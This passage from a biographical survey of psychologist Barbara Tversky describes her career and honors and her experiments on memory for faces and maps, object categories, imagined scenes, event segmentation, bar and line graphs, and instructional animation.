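# Barbara Tversky: Her Career, Her Research on Spatial Thought and Her Remarks on AI

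## Education, posts and honors

Barbara Tversky is an American cognitive psychologist and professor emerita at Stanford University and at Teachers College, Columbia University. She studies spatial cognition, or how people perceive, remember and reason about places, objects, their own bodies and the relations among them. For more than fifty years she has run experiments on memory for pictures and maps, on how people divide what they watch into events, and on the diagrams, sketches and gestures they use to think. She argues from this work that spatial thinking is the foundation of abstract thought, and she presented that view to general readers in her book *Mind in Motion* (2019).

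Many readers know her surname better from the research of her husband, Amos Tversky. He studied how people make inferences, predictions and decisions under uncertainty, as the MacArthur Foundation notes in *Amos Tversky*, and did much of this work with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The two men asked why people misjudge probabilities. Barbara Tversky has also studied systematic errors, but in people's sense of where things are, such as remembering a city as farther north than it is.

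### Michigan: words or pictures in memory

All of Tversky's degrees are in psychology from the University of Michigan: a BA in 1963, an MA in 1965 and a PhD in 1969 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). She trained at the university's Human Performance Center, under the direction of Arthur Melton and Paul Fitts, when psychologists had only recently begun to describe the mind as a processor of information. In *This Week's Citation* (1984), she remembered enormous filing cabinets of preprints and a building full of conflicting claims about memory. She noticed in particular the claim that short-term memory, which holds a telephone number for the few seconds it takes to dial it, works in sounds or words. Psychologists regarded short-term memory as the gateway to long-term memory, so if it held only words, a person's lasting memory of a face or a smell had to be a verbal description.

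According to *Barbara Tversky*, a profile on the science website Edge, Tversky took up visual and spatial thinking because it was unexplored and because people dismissed it as something language could explain. She set out to find evidence against that view.

The dispute about short-term memory reflected a larger one about mental representations, meaning whatever in the mind stands for something else. On the propositional view, the mind stores what a person knows about cats as statements, such as "a cat has claws" and "a cat has a head". These statements need not be in English, but like sentences they combine separate symbols and can be true or false, and they don't look like a cat. On the imagery view, some of this knowledge keeps the animal's layout. In the image, the head is at the front of the body and takes up more room than the claws, so a person can "look" at the image and read off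 facts that nobody ever put into words.

Her first published experiment, which appeared in *Perception & Psychophysics* in 1969, required items that people could hold in mind as either pictures or words, and a way to tell which form they had used. She used schematic faces with names. Salthouse (1974) borrowed the faces for *Using selective interference to investigate spatial memory representations* and described them there. The head was a tall or a wide oval, the eyes were dark or open, and the mouth was straight or smiling, giving eight faces. Tversky varied how similar the faces were and how similar their names were independently, so two faces could look alike and have quite different names, or the reverse.

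She then steered what participants expected. The pictorial test amounted to asking participants whether they had just seen this person, and the verbal test to asking whether they had seen a particular named person. In early versions, which she never submitted for publication, Tversky counted mistakes because she expected someone who remembers a picture to confuse it with similar pictures. The mistakes fit her prediction but were too few, so she switched to reaction time, then a new measure, and timed how long people took to judge a test item "same" or "different".

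People were faster to say "same" when the test item came in the form they expected. They were slower to say "different" when the test item resembled the remembered one in that form. For example, people expecting a face hesitated over a look-alike, and people expecting a name hesitated over a similar name. The slower "different" responses are the better evidence, because quick "same" responses might show only that people were ready for one kind of test, whereas a look-alike should delay only somebody who is comparing looks. Whether people had first seen a face or a name made no difference. In a later summary, *Pictorial representations in adults and children*, Tversky (1979) noted that a pictorial code sped up the comparison with a face in both cases. People who were given a name but expected a face could therefore call up the face beforehand.

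People could store the same item in short-term memory as a picture or as a word, depending on how they expected to use it. This was evidence against the view that short-term memory is purely verbal. By 1984 more than 150 publications had cited the paper.

Salthouse, a doctoral student at the same Michigan center, found evidence that people don't remember Tversky's faces as strings of words. The faces differed in only three features, so a participant could have silently rehearsed "wide, dark-eyed, smiling" and would then also have been slow to reject a face that shared two of the three. Salthouse, who was studying the general question of whether visual images exist, had 36 students judge whether two of the faces, shown four seconds apart, were the same. Twelve had nothing else to remember, twelve had a verbal load (which seven letters he had circled in a grid of 25), and twelve had a spatial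 load (where in the grid the circles were). On a scale of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the students with no load and those remembering letters both scored 0.89, while those remembering positions scored 0.76. If the students had been remembering the faces as words, remembering letters should have lowered their accuracy too.

### Jerusalem and the imagery debate

Tversky started teaching before she finished her doctorate, as an assistant professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 1968 to 1970. She then spent two postdoctoral years in the United States, first at Stanford on a fellowship from the US National Institute of Mental Health and then at the University of Oregon. She returned to the Hebrew University from 1972 to 1978 and held a visiting post at Michigan in 1974.

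Tversky continued to study pictures and words in these years. *Encoding processes in recognition and recall* (1973) extended the idea of the face experiment to ordinary memory tests, using pictures of objects. People who expect to pick out the right picture from a similar one do well to store how the object looked, while those who expect to list the objects from memory do better to store and organize their names.

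In the 1979 paper, Tversky examined how abstract a picture-like memory can be. Twenty students at the Hebrew University saw two items side by side and judged, as fast as they could, whether both referred to the same kind of object. They took 997 milliseconds on average to say "same" to two different drawings, such as two quite different pairs of scissors, and 1,005 to a drawing and a printed word. (Identical drawings took 769.) If they had compared the items by naming them, the two different drawings should have taken longer, because naming a picture takes time and there were two to name. Tversky concluded that adults compare such drawings on general visual properties, such as the body, legs and tail that any drawing of a cow must have, rather than by name. Children aged six and nine were quicker with a picture and a word than with two drawings, which suggests that they did rely on naming.

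By then other laboratories had produced much of the evidence for mental images, which Tversky reviewed in the same paper. Roger Shepard and his collaborators had found that the time people need to match two figures increases linearly with the angle between them, as if they were mentally rotating one to fit the other. Stephen Kosslyn had asked people about the parts of animals and found that they confirmed large parts faster than small ones when they formed an image. When they did not, their speed depended on how closely the words were related. For example, people who picture a cat should confirm its head before its claws, while people who rely on a list of facts may confirm the claws first.

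None of this settled the dispute, partly because the propositional side no longer claimed that people think in words. In 1984 Tversky likened the sides to those in a religious war. Dualists held that memory contains both images and language. Their best-known theory is dual coding, which Clark and Paivio (1987) describe as a verbal and a nonverbal system that work separately but are connected. Unitarians held that propositions underlie both words and pictures. Salthouse's result does not count against this position, since an abstract proposition need not compete with a list of letters. Agnostics thought the question was undecidable in principle.

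Tversky's own answer was pragmatic. She wrote that there is fundamentally only one kind of representation, neural, but that it still makes sense to distinguish kinds at a higher level if experiments can detect the consequences of the distinction. She also suspected that the propositional view owed some of its appeal to an illusion: "When we think about thinking, we think we are thinking in words."

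The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Barbara G. Tversky* describes her later work as a challenge to both classical views of spatial representations, that they reduce to language-like propositions and that they are faithful internal images. On her account, people's memory of a space reflects how they perceive it and act in it, and differs from the real layout in regular ways.

### Stanford and Teachers College

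By her own record, Tversky spent 1977–78 at Stanford as a visiting scholar and joined the faculty in 1978. The visiting year explains the earlier start date in *In Honor Of… Barbara Tversky*, where FABBS, a federation of scientific societies in psychology and brain science, dates her work at Stanford from 1977 to 2006. The faculty directory in Stanford's *Psychology* pages gives 1978 to 2005, "when she took early retirement". Stanford's dates are therefore the ones to use for the appointment, although Tversky lists her professorship as ending in 2006, the year she became emerita.

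She was a senior lecturer for her first eight years there and in that time published two of her major papers, on distortions in memory for maps (1981) and on the parts of objects (1984). She became an associate professor in 1986 and a full professor in 1991. After a fellowship at the Russell Sage Foundation in New York in 2004–05, she moved to Teachers College as professor of psychology and education, and became emerita in 2022. She has also been an affiliate of Columbia's computer science department since 2019. She held visiting professorships at Mälardalen University in Sweden from 2015 to 2019 and at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris in 2019.

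Most of Tversky's work since the 1980s has been joint, and her publication list covers many topics. She studied how the parts of things shape the categories people put them in with Kathleen Hemenway, and errors in memory for maps and graphs with Diane Schiano. Nancy Franklin and David Bryant worked with her on how people keep track of objects in scenes they have only read about, and her doctoral student Holly Taylor worked with her on descriptions of whole environments. She and another doctoral student, Jeffrey Zacks, studied how observers divide activity into events. She also studied how retelling a story affects memory of it with Elizabeth Marsh, and spatial perspective in American Sign Language with Karen Emmorey. Masaki Suwa and Tversky examined what architects see in their own sketches. She reviewed research on whether animations help people learn with Julie Morrison and Mireille Betrancourt,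 and worked on the automatic design of assembly instructions with Julie Heiser and the computer scientists Maneesh Agrawala and Pat Hanrahan. During her Columbia years she worked with James Corter and Jeffrey Nickerson on diagrams in the design of information systems, with Azadeh Jamalian on gesture and thinking about time, and with Steven Feiner on augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world.

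### Honors and offices

Her earliest listed award is a 1990 Distinguished Software Award from EDUCOM/NCRIPTAL, for a set of classic psychology experiments that students could run on a Macintosh. She received a Phi Beta Kappa prize for excellence in teaching in 1999. Three learned societies also recognized her research. The Association for Psychological Science, a general society of research psychologists, made her a fellow in 1995. The Cognitive Science Society, which brings together psychologists, linguists, philosophers and AI researchers, made her a fellow in 2002 for her influence across those fields. The Society of Experimental Psychologists, a small body that elects members for distinguished laboratory work, admitted her in 2004. In 2013 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members come from scholarship, the arts and public life, elected her in its psychological sciences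 section.

Tversky sat on the governing boards of the Psychonomic Society (2001–2007) and the Cognitive Science Society (2003–2009). She headed the US delegation to the International Union of Psychological Science in 2004 and served on the union's executive committee from 2004 to 2012. She also belonged to the National Academies committee that produced *Learning to Think Spatially* (2006), a report on spatial thinking in education. As president of the Association for Psychological Science in 2018–2019, she titled her presidential symposium "Making Thinking Visible" and invited speakers on film, drawing, dance, architecture and music.

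On June 17, 2020, she received the Kampé de Fériet Award from a conference much closer to computing, the International Conference on Information Processing and Management of Uncertainty in Knowledge-Based Systems (IPMU). Knowledge-based systems, a long-standing branch of AI, are programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. The conference deals with how they should reason when information is incomplete or vague. IPMU gives the award for exceptional contributions to information processing and the management of uncertainty. Its first recipient, in 1992, was Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Later recipients include Vladimir Vapnik, for his statistical theory of machine learning, and Joseph Halpern, for work on reasoning about knowledge and uncertainty, according to *Tomaso Poggio presented with the 2022 Kampe de Feriet award*, from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

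The prize has strong ties to AI, but Tversky won it for her research on memory, thought, spatial models and event perception, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Barbara Tversky Receives Kampé de Fériet Award*. The article also names Kahneman among the earlier recipients, for his research on decisions under uncertainty. Tversky accepted the award online and gave a keynote on how action shapes thought. Later that year she took part in a public debate on artificial intelligence.

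## How people remember maps, imagine scenes and divide up events, 1981 to 2001

Tversky's experiments with faces had shown that people can hold a picture in mind. At Stanford she asked what people keep and what they change when they remember a place, an object or an activity. Few people can say how they remember a map, but a mistake that most people make is a clue to how they do it.

### Maps: alignment and rotation

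In *Distortions in Memory for Maps* (1981), Tversky tested Stanford students on the directions between well-known cities. Each student looked at a circle with an N at the top, imagined the first city of a pair at the circle's center and drew an arrow toward the second.

One pair was Philadelphia and Rome. Rome, at about 41.9° north, is roughly 210 kilometers farther north than Philadelphia, at about 40.0°. Of 59 students, 78% placed Rome south of Philadelphia, 12% placed the two level and 10% placed Rome to the north. If the students had just forgotten or guessed, their errors should have gone both ways.

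Tversky called the cause alignment. Exact positions are hard to remember, so people remember where a thing is relative to its neighbors, and they remember the two as more closely lined up than they are. Europe as a whole lies farther north than the United States, so a person who mentally lines the two up moves Europe's cities south, and Rome, near Europe's southern edge, ends up opposite the southern states. People also tend to put South America directly beneath North America, although most of it lies farther east. Lima is east of Miami, but 86% of 51 students placed it to the west. When Tversky showed 215 students a correct world map and one with the continents lined up more neatly, 63% chose the neater map as more accurate.

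She called a related error "rotation". A long or lopsided shape seems to have a top and a bottom, and people mentally turn it until these line up with north and south. San Francisco Bay runs from northwest to southeast, but local people tend to remember it as running straight north to south. This makes Berkeley, on the eastern shore, seem east of Palo Alto, on the western shore. Berkeley is actually west of Palo Alto, and 72% of 95 students got this wrong. Tversky also asked 60 students to place a paper cutout of South America in a frame marked with compass directions, and 75% placed it too upright. *Rotation, orientation and cognitive mapping* (1994) reports a similar error for cities in Israel, where people's judgments of direction were off by the predicted 15° counterclockwise.

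People can't be making all these errors simply by reasoning from climate. Rome's mild winters might lead them to place it too far south, but climate doesn't indicate whether Lima is east or west of Miami, and it can't explain errors on invented maps. Tversky had 24 students study four invented maps, each with four lettered cities, for one minute per map. She scored one critical pair of cities on each map, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for the error she had predicted and 0 for a vertical or horizontal line. The average total was −1.46 on a scale from −4 to +4.

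The students also misremembered places they knew from everyday experience. All 45 who drew usable sketch maps of the Palo Alto area showed a 60° intersection as a right angle, although one of the two roads was the main entrance to their university.

Warning people about the two errors didn't help either. Some students memorized the positions of meaningless shapes and then stuck cutouts of them into empty frames. On the same scale, those who had been told about the errors and asked to avoid them averaged −1.97, compared with −2.05 for those who had not. Students who could look at the originals while they worked averaged only −0.62, so most of the error arises in memory rather than in perception. The experiments don't establish when the memory error occurs. Tversky thought people might straighten a map as they store it, or later, when they work out an answer from incomplete knowledge.

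### Objects: why people say "chair"

People can call the same object furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair, but they usually say "chair". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level. Children learn basic-level words first, and adults are quickest to confirm that an object belongs to a category at this level. When Rosch's team asked people to list the features of categories, people listed many more for "chair" than for "furniture", but only a few more for "kitchen chair" than for "chair".

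Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, examined which kind of feature accounted for the difference between category levels. They took the feature lists that Rosch's team had collected for clothing, fruit, furniture, musical instruments, tools and vehicles, and separated parts from other features. A feature counted as a part if it fit a sentence such as "a saw has a handle", so "blade" counted but "sharp" did not. Parts made up 20% of the features at the general level (furniture), 64% at the basic level (chair) and 60% at the specific level (kitchen chair).

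The contrast is weaker in the lists as people first wrote them, before Rosch's judges struck out features that were not true of every member of a category and added others. In those original lists, the share of features that were parts still rose from 38% at the general level to 66% at the basic level, and was 58% at the specific level.

Tversky and Hemenway explained the jump by noting that parts have both a characteristic look and a use. A handle is long, thin and about the right size for a hand, and people grasp it. A seat is a flat, squarish surface at about knee height, and people sit on it. The names of such parts therefore describe both look and use, unlike "red" or "heavy". Someone who recognizes the parts of an unfamiliar tool can guess what to do with it. Pieces of furniture in general have too little shape in common for this. Kitchen chairs and armchairs have much the same parts,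 so knowing which kind of chair something is adds less. The basic level is the most general one at which people can infer what a thing does from how it looks.

Living things were a harder test, because even the broadest biological categories are based on bodily form. All birds and fish have heads and eyes, so people could have listed many parts for "animal". Tversky and Hemenway found that people rarely did so, but listed many more parts for "bird" and "fish".

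Murphy (1991) offered a rival explanation in which parts are not essential. On this view, a category works as the basic level when it is informative and easy to distinguish from its neighbors, whatever features make it so. Parts accompany these advantages because they give objects their shapes and functions. It is hard to decide between the two explanations using lists of features for real objects, since chairs and tables differ in their parts and are also informative, distinct categories. The lists show that people mostly know about parts at the basic level, but not that a basic level requires them.

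### Imagined scenes: gravity and the body

People also keep track of the objects around them without looking. Tversky and Nancy Franklin studied how people do this in places they have only read about. *Spatial Mental Models* (Tversky, 1991) describes the experiments, which the two published in 1990.

Students read stories that put them in the middle of a scene. In one, "you" stand near an escalator on the second floor of a hotel, with a fountain to your left, a tavern below you, a barbershop behind you, a gift shop ahead and a banner overhead. The students then read that they had turned to face, for example, the barbershop, and answered questions on a computer about what was now at their head, feet, front, back, left or right. After a round of questions, they read that they had turned again. In most of the experiments nobody told the students to form an image, and they never saw a picture.

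The table gives the average time, in seconds, that readers took to name an object on each axis of the body in three of these experiments.

| Axis | Upright | Upright, with instructions to imagine turning | Reclining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head/feet | 1.57 | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| Front/back | 1.84 | 1.81 | 2.26 |
| Left/right | 2.21 | 2.26 | 3.25 |

If readers consulted the scene like a picture in front of them, they should have taken equally long to answer questions about every direction. A more serious rival explanation was mental rotation, which takes longer for larger angles. On this account, a reader imagines facing the barbershop and then turns toward whatever the question is about. The object in front requires no turn, objects to the left, right, overhead and underfoot require a 90° turn, and the object behind requires a 180° turn. Readers should therefore be fastest for the front and slowest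 for the back, with the other four directions equal and in between.

The results contradict this. Readers were faster for head and feet than for front, and faster for back than for left and right. The averages in the table also conflict with rotation. If time grew in proportion to the angle, all three rows would be equal, because front (0°) and back (180°) average 90°, the same as the other two axes. Even readers whom Franklin and Tversky told to imagine themselves turning showed the same order of response times as everyone else.

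Franklin and Tversky proposed instead that readers locate the objects in a spatial framework, a mental structure made of the body's three axes. People can use an axis more quickly when its two ends differ more clearly. For someone standing up, the ends of the head/feet axis are easy to tell apart because the head and feet are very different and because the axis lines up with gravity, which makes up and down unlike each other everywhere. When the person turns around, the sky or ceiling also stays above and the ground or floor stays below, while the objects in front and to the left change.

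The front/back axis is not tied to a fixed direction in the world, but people can do very different things at its two ends. They see, reach and walk forward, and do these things backward badly or not at all. Left and right are nearly mirror images, and a person has to know which way is front to tell which is which. These differences explain why head/feet comes first in the upright columns, front/back second and left/right last.

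Readers might have answered faster about the head and feet only because the objects there never changed as the stories turned the upright reader around, which left less to update. In the reclining stories, the reader lay down and rolled from side to side, and the objects beyond the head and feet still stayed the same. But gravity no longer ran along the head/feet axis, and a person lying down can't walk anywhere, so the framework predicts that front/back should now be fastest. Readers did answer fastest for front/back, at 2.26 seconds against 2.42 for head/feet. This switch is the best evidence for the theory, because neither rival predicts it and the unchanging objects at the head and feet can't explain it.

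Maki and Marek, working at another university, also found that people judged above and below fastest, then front and back, then right and left.

The framework describes what people do when they adopt one person's position, but they don't always adopt one. Franklin, Tversky and Coon (1992), in *Switching points of view in spatial mental models*, wrote stories with two observers. In one, you and your cousin Ted stand in a hayloft, sometimes facing different ways, and the questions are about the objects around each of you. The researchers expected readers to take each position in turn, which should have produced the upright order for both people. That order appeared in only one of the situations they tried. Readers seemed to adopt a neutral view that covered both observers, perhaps because holding one larger scene in mind was less work than switching between two smaller ones.

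### Routes, surveys and the cognitive collage

A neutral view of this kind raises the question of whether readers store a scene as the text presented it or something more general from which they can produce different views. Tversky studied this question with Holly Taylor.

Guidebooks describe places in two ways. A route description takes the view of someone traveling through the place ("you turn left onto Maple Street and see the park on your right"), while a survey description takes a view from above and uses compass terms ("Maple Street runs along the southern border of the park"). In *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky (1992) wrote a description of each kind for four invented places: a resort area, a small town, a zoo and a convention center. In the first experiment, they analyzed the answers of 30 students. Each student read two route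 and two survey texts up to four times, then judged statements about each place as true or false and drew a map of it from memory.

Some statements repeated sentences from the text. Others required an inference and were written in both styles. A student who had read only a description of the town from above might have to judge whether somebody driving from the Town Hall to the gas station passes Maple Street on the right. If readers store a place from the viewpoint of the text, switching viewpoints should make them slower or less accurate.

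Once students had learned a place, they could answer from either viewpoint. Those who read route texts and those who read survey texts did equally well on both route and survey inferences. Route texts did take longer to study (497 seconds on average, against 365 for survey texts), and the maps students drew after reading them contained slightly more errors (1.31 against 0.68, out of a possible 12.5).

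The same test detected that students were faster and more accurate on sentences they had read than on inferences, so it is less likely that the test found no difference just because it was too crude. Taylor and Tversky repeated the result in three more experiments. In the last, students read a single text and didn't know that they would have to draw a map or answer questions in the other style.

Taylor and Tversky concluded that readers build a spatial mental model of a scene, which records its parts and their relations and which they can consult from more than one viewpoint. They compared it to an architect's scale model of a town, which a person can look at from any side but not from every side at once. The mental model differs from a mental image, which shows a scene from one position, and from a memory of the sentences, which readers seem to keep separately and use for statements they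 have seen before.

However, students drew the landmarks on their maps in roughly the order the text had mentioned them. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.22 for the order in the other description of the same place. Tversky took this to mean that people rebuild the model piece by piece, in the order they first put it together.

Avramides et al. (2013) later had people read stories in which the main character turned to face a new direction, and then tested them on where things were. The participants seemed to rely on the layout as they had first learned it, not on one they had updated during the story. Turning their own bodies to match the character didn't help, and neither did trying to picture the new arrangement. People can evidently answer from a new viewpoint, as Taylor and Tversky found, but this doesn't mean that they mentally rotate the scene when the character turns.

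Taylor and Tversky's texts were also unusually clear, and the questions concerned only simple relations such as "north of" and "on your left". None required an exact distance or angle. In the 1981 experiments, people got angles and exact positions wrong. Both sets of results can be right, because readers can know that the gas station is south of Maple Street and still misjudge the angle between two roads.

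Psychologists commonly spoke of a "cognitive map", as if people carried a small chart of the world in their heads. In *Cognitive maps, cognitive collages, and spatial mental models*, Tversky (1993) called this too restrictive and proposed the term "cognitive collage" for most of what people know about places. A collage consists of different kinds of scraps, such as a remembered map, a walk, a view and a fact heard from someone, which may contradict one another. A person might learn that Madrid is level with Philadelphia and that Rome is north of Madrid, and still place Rome south of Philadelphia. No one could draw all three beliefs on a single map. Tversky had already written in 1981 that "cognitive maps may be impossible figures."

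Tversky reserved the term "spatial mental model" for people's mental representations of places that are simple or that they know well. People have a coherent grasp of where things are in these places, and can reason from it and take different viewpoints, though they may still judge distances and angles poorly.

### Events: where one ends and the next begins

Zacks and Tversky (1997) wrote in *What's Happening?* that people experience a continuous flow of activity but talk about separate events, usually with smaller events inside larger ones. They asked whether people also perceive activity this way or only talk about it this way.

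For the full study, *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* (2001), Zacks, Tversky and Iyer filmed everyday activities such as making a bed and assembling a saxophone. To study event segmentation, the division of continuous activity into events with beginnings and ends, they used a method that the psychologist Darren Newtson had introduced in the 1970s. Participants watched each film twice, pressing a key whenever they judged that one meaningful unit of activity had ended and another had begun. They marked the largest units that seemed natural in one viewing and the smallest in the other.

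A viewer who paid attention to different things on the two viewings could easily have marked the end of a large unit in the middle of a small one. To see how well the two sets of key presses matched, the researchers measured how far each large boundary was from the nearest small one and compared this with the distance expected if the sets were unrelated. The boundaries were closer together than expected by chance. For example, viewers who marked the end of "putting on the bottom sheet" tended to have marked the end of a smaller action, such as tucking in a corner, at about the same moment.

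Some participants also described each unit as they marked it, and nearly all of their descriptions were of actions on objects. The object usually changed from one large unit to the next, as from the sheet to the blanket to the pillows. Within a large unit, the object stayed the same and the action changed, as when the person unfolded the sheet, spread it and smoothed it. The large units also corresponded to goals, and the small ones to the steps toward them. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) compared events to objects, which also have parts and belong to categories. The handle of a tool connects its look to its use, and in a similar way a visible change of object often coincides with a change of goal, which can't be seen directly.

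Describing the activity made the nesting tighter, perhaps because people who have to name what they see organize it more neatly. Language may therefore create some of the structure, but not all of it, because the nesting also appeared among participants who only pressed the key. *The shape of action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) cites several later experiments in which large and small units again formed a hierarchy.

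In 2001 the researchers explained the boundaries largely by what viewers know. A person who understands how beds get made can recognize the steps and group them by their goals. Zacks later developed a theory based on prediction, which Kurby and Zacks (2008) set out. On this theory, people watching somebody wrap a present constantly predict what will happen next, and they are mostly right while a step is under way. When the step ends, the next movement is harder to predict, so their predictions fail and they update their understanding of the situation. They experience this update as the start of a new event, which makes boundaries a side effect of prediction. Goals still matter, because someone who knows what a person is trying to do can predict more, but viewers can also notice boundaries in an activity whose goal they don't know.

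## Diagrams, sketches and gesture, 1991 to the present

Tversky's experiments on maps, scenes and events dealt with spaces that people live in, watch or read about. From the early 1990s she also studied the spaces that people make in order to think. She wrote in *Some Ways of Thinking*, "When thoughts overwhelm the mind, the mind puts them into the world." Externalization is the general term for putting thought into the world as a gesture, sketch, list, map or diagram, where people can inspect and change it.

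Tversky (2011), in *Visualizing Thought*, pointed out that people express groups, orders and one-to-one matches without words when they arrange things at home. They keep the forks apart from the knives, line up ingredients in the order they will use them, and give each guest one plate and one glass. People arrange marks on a page in the same ways, even for things that have no location, such as the meals of the day. They can do this with their hands too, but gestures don't stay in view to be compared and regrouped as marks on paper do.

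### Time, quantity and preference on a page

In *Cross-cultural and developmental trends in graphic productions*, Tversky, Kugelmass and Winter (1991) tested whether the way people place abstract things on a page varies with the direction in which they read. It should vary if people only follow the habits of their schooling. If people everywhere place things in similar ways, the reason may lie in the body and the physical world. The study compared English-speaking Americans, who read from left to right, with Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking Israelis, who read from right to left. Participants ranged from four-year-olds to college students.

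The experimenter asked each child to think about breakfast, lunch and dinner. The experimenter then put a sticker for lunch in the middle of a square page and had the child add stickers for the other two meals. The quantity task used a handful of candy, a bagful and a supermarket shelf full. In the preference task, children thought of a television show they loved, one they disliked and one they sort of liked.

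A few of the youngest children scattered the stickers or piled them up, as if the meals were separate things or all one thing. Most preschoolers and everyone older put them in a line. Children did this earliest for time, then for quantity, then for preference. Using spacing to show intervals was much harder. When the meals were breakfast, a morning snack and dinner, only children of 11 or 12 reliably put the first two closer together, even with heavy prompting. Even the youngest could use stickers to show that two dolls on a table were close together and a third was farther away, so they lacked the idea that a gap on paper can represent a gap in time, not the ability to show distance.

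The direction of the line depended on what it stood for. English speakers mostly drew time from left to right and Arabic speakers from right to left. Hebrew speakers were divided, perhaps because they write numbers from left to right and see more Western text. Reading direction made no difference for quantity and preference. Speakers of all three languages were equally likely to put the larger amount of candy or the preferred show on the left, on the right or at the top, and they avoided putting it at the bottom.

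Tversky explained the difference with the same facts about gravity and the body that she had used for imagined scenes. Piles grow upward as things are added, so "more" and "better" go up. Nothing comparable favors left or right, so a habit such as reading can set the direction.

Later work supports Tversky's claim about reading. The review *Abstract concepts* describes experiments in which Fuhrman and Boroditsky found opposite directions for English and Hebrew speakers, a clearer contrast than the one in 1991. *Time and Space in Tzeltal* covers twelve speakers of a Mayan language, most of whom could barely read. Only two showed any consistent tendency to order time from left to right. Some stacked events vertically, with the past at the bottom, or arranged them from west to east. This is a problem for Tversky's further suggestion that people prefer a horizontal line for time because they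 mostly move horizontally. All three of her groups preferred a horizontal line, but all three came from societies with schools and books.

Even "up is more" has exceptions. Tversky surveyed college textbooks and found that nearly all diagrams of evolution put humans at the top and the earliest life at the bottom, while diagrams of language families typically put the ancestor at the top and its descendants below. Both layouts make sense, and readers have to work out which one applies.

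### Bars and lines

Marks on a page also carry meaning. A bar encloses one quantity and separates it from the next, while a line connects two points as a path connects two places. In *Bars and Lines* (1999), Zacks and Tversky asked whether this difference affects how readers interpret a graph.

They showed 69 Stanford students a graph with two points, A and B, drawn either as bars or as a line, and asked for a one-sentence description. Of the 33 who saw bars, 28 compared the points ("A is larger than B" or similar). All 36 who saw a line described a trend, for example that Y falls as X rises. With only two points, both kinds of sentence contain the same information, so the difference must come from the drawing.

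These graphs had no subject matter, so readers had little besides their form to interpret. In a second experiment, 106 students therefore received graphs of height, either for females and males or for 10- and 12-year-olds. A trend makes sense only for age, which is continuous, because sex was treated as two categories.

| Graph | Comparisons | Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, female and male | 28 | 0 |
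| Line, female and male | 22 | 3 |
| Bars, two ages | 28 | 2 |
| Line, two ages | 9 | 14 |

When a line connected females and males, three of 25 students described a trend, and one of them wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is." Zacks and Tversky calculated that the type of graph had about twice the effect of the subject matter. But the counts suggest a narrower conclusion, that the line changed most descriptions only when a trend made sense.

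The effect also worked in reverse. When 99 students drew graphs from sentences, they drew relatively more bars for "height is greater" and more lines for "height increases".

The participants probably hadn't learned a rule at school, since few had studied statistics. When the researchers asked 32 other undergraduates, only nine knew of any convention for choosing between the two types, and only three of those described one based on the message the graph was meant to convey. Zacks and Tversky thought people had picked up a convention without being able to state it, much as they do with grammar. In their account, bars have a slight natural advantage for comparisons, which leads designers to use them. Readers come to expect bars, and this gives designers a further reason to use them.

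Fygenson, Padilla and Bertini (2025), in *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization*, cite the result as strong precedent for their theory of how a graph's design makes some information more likely to reach readers. They argue that a graph can communicate several things at once, some more strongly than others, and that readers differ in what they take from it. They object to the idea that each message has one best type of graph.

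### When pictures move

In *Animation*, Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002) stated a general rule for cases like these, which they called the congruence principle. The structure and content of a graphic should correspond to those of the idea it is meant to convey. For example, people think of a route as a series of turns, so a good route map is organized around turns.

Tversky and her two coauthors reviewed experiments that used animation to teach people how complex systems work, and found little evidence that it helped, although animation seems ideal for showing change over time because it changes over time itself. Many of the apparent successes came from unfair comparisons. In one study of the circulatory system, the animated heart included the pathways of the blood and the still picture did not. In another, on problems about speed and distance, students saw either dashes moving at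 different speeds or what amounted to a table of numbers. Some experimenters let only the animation group interact with the material or predict what would happen next, and both help learning on their own. Kieras taught students to operate a fictional "Star Trek Phaser Bank" and let them keep their diagrams during the test, so those with the animation may have read the answers off it without understanding the system any better.

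The criticism is less convincing for a study of Pythagoras's theorem. Students who saw squares shear and rotate continuously did better than those who saw the same steps on paper or one at a time on a screen. Tversky and her coauthors objected that the continuous version contained intermediate movements that the others left out. That is true, but those movements are what animation adds. They also conceded that if some information is easier to convey by animation, that is reason enough to use it.

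They proposed a second rule, the apprehension principle, to explain the failures: people must be able to perceive and understand a graphic readily and accurately. Generations of painters, for example, got the legs of galloping horses wrong because the legs move too fast to see. The experiments on event segmentation had also shown that people tend to divide continuous activity into steps, so a row of still pictures may match their thinking better than a film. Tversky and her coauthors recommended simple animations that learners can stop, replay and slow down.

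Researchers who pooled the experiments reached a more favorable conclusion about animation. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies and found an average advantage for animation of 0.37 standard deviations. That would put the average student taught with animation ahead of about 64% of those taught with still pictures. Berney and Bétrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, combined 140 comparisons from 61 studies and found a smaller advantage of 0.23 standard deviations. Bétrancourt was one of Tversky's coauthors in 2002.

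So the early conclusion that animation brings no benefit was too pessimistic. The averages don't resolve the objection about unequal content, though, because averaging doesn't correct unfair comparisons. Höffler and Leutner found by far the largest advantage, 1.06, for learning physical procedures, which fits the 2002 suggestion that animation should help most with the manner and fine timing of movements. They also found a large advantage, 0.76, for realistic animations such as video, which is harder to reconcile with the advice to keep animations schematic.

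### From people's instructions to software

The two principles are goals for a designer and don't specify what to draw. To find that out, Tversky and her colleagues first had ordinary people make the graphics.

Tversky and Paul Lee began by studying routes. They stopped students outside a dormitory and asked those who knew the way to a nearby fast-food restaurant to draw a map or write directions. The maps were wrong in consistent ways. Students turned most corners into right angles, drew roads as either straight or curved, lengthened short sections with many turns and shortened long sections with none. The written directions left out the same details, with "take a right" used for a turn of any angle. Maneesh Agrawala and Chris Stolte used these findings in a program that drew route maps on demand, keeping the turns clear without preserving exact lengths and angles. The program deliberately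 used distortions much like those Tversky had found in people's memory for maps.

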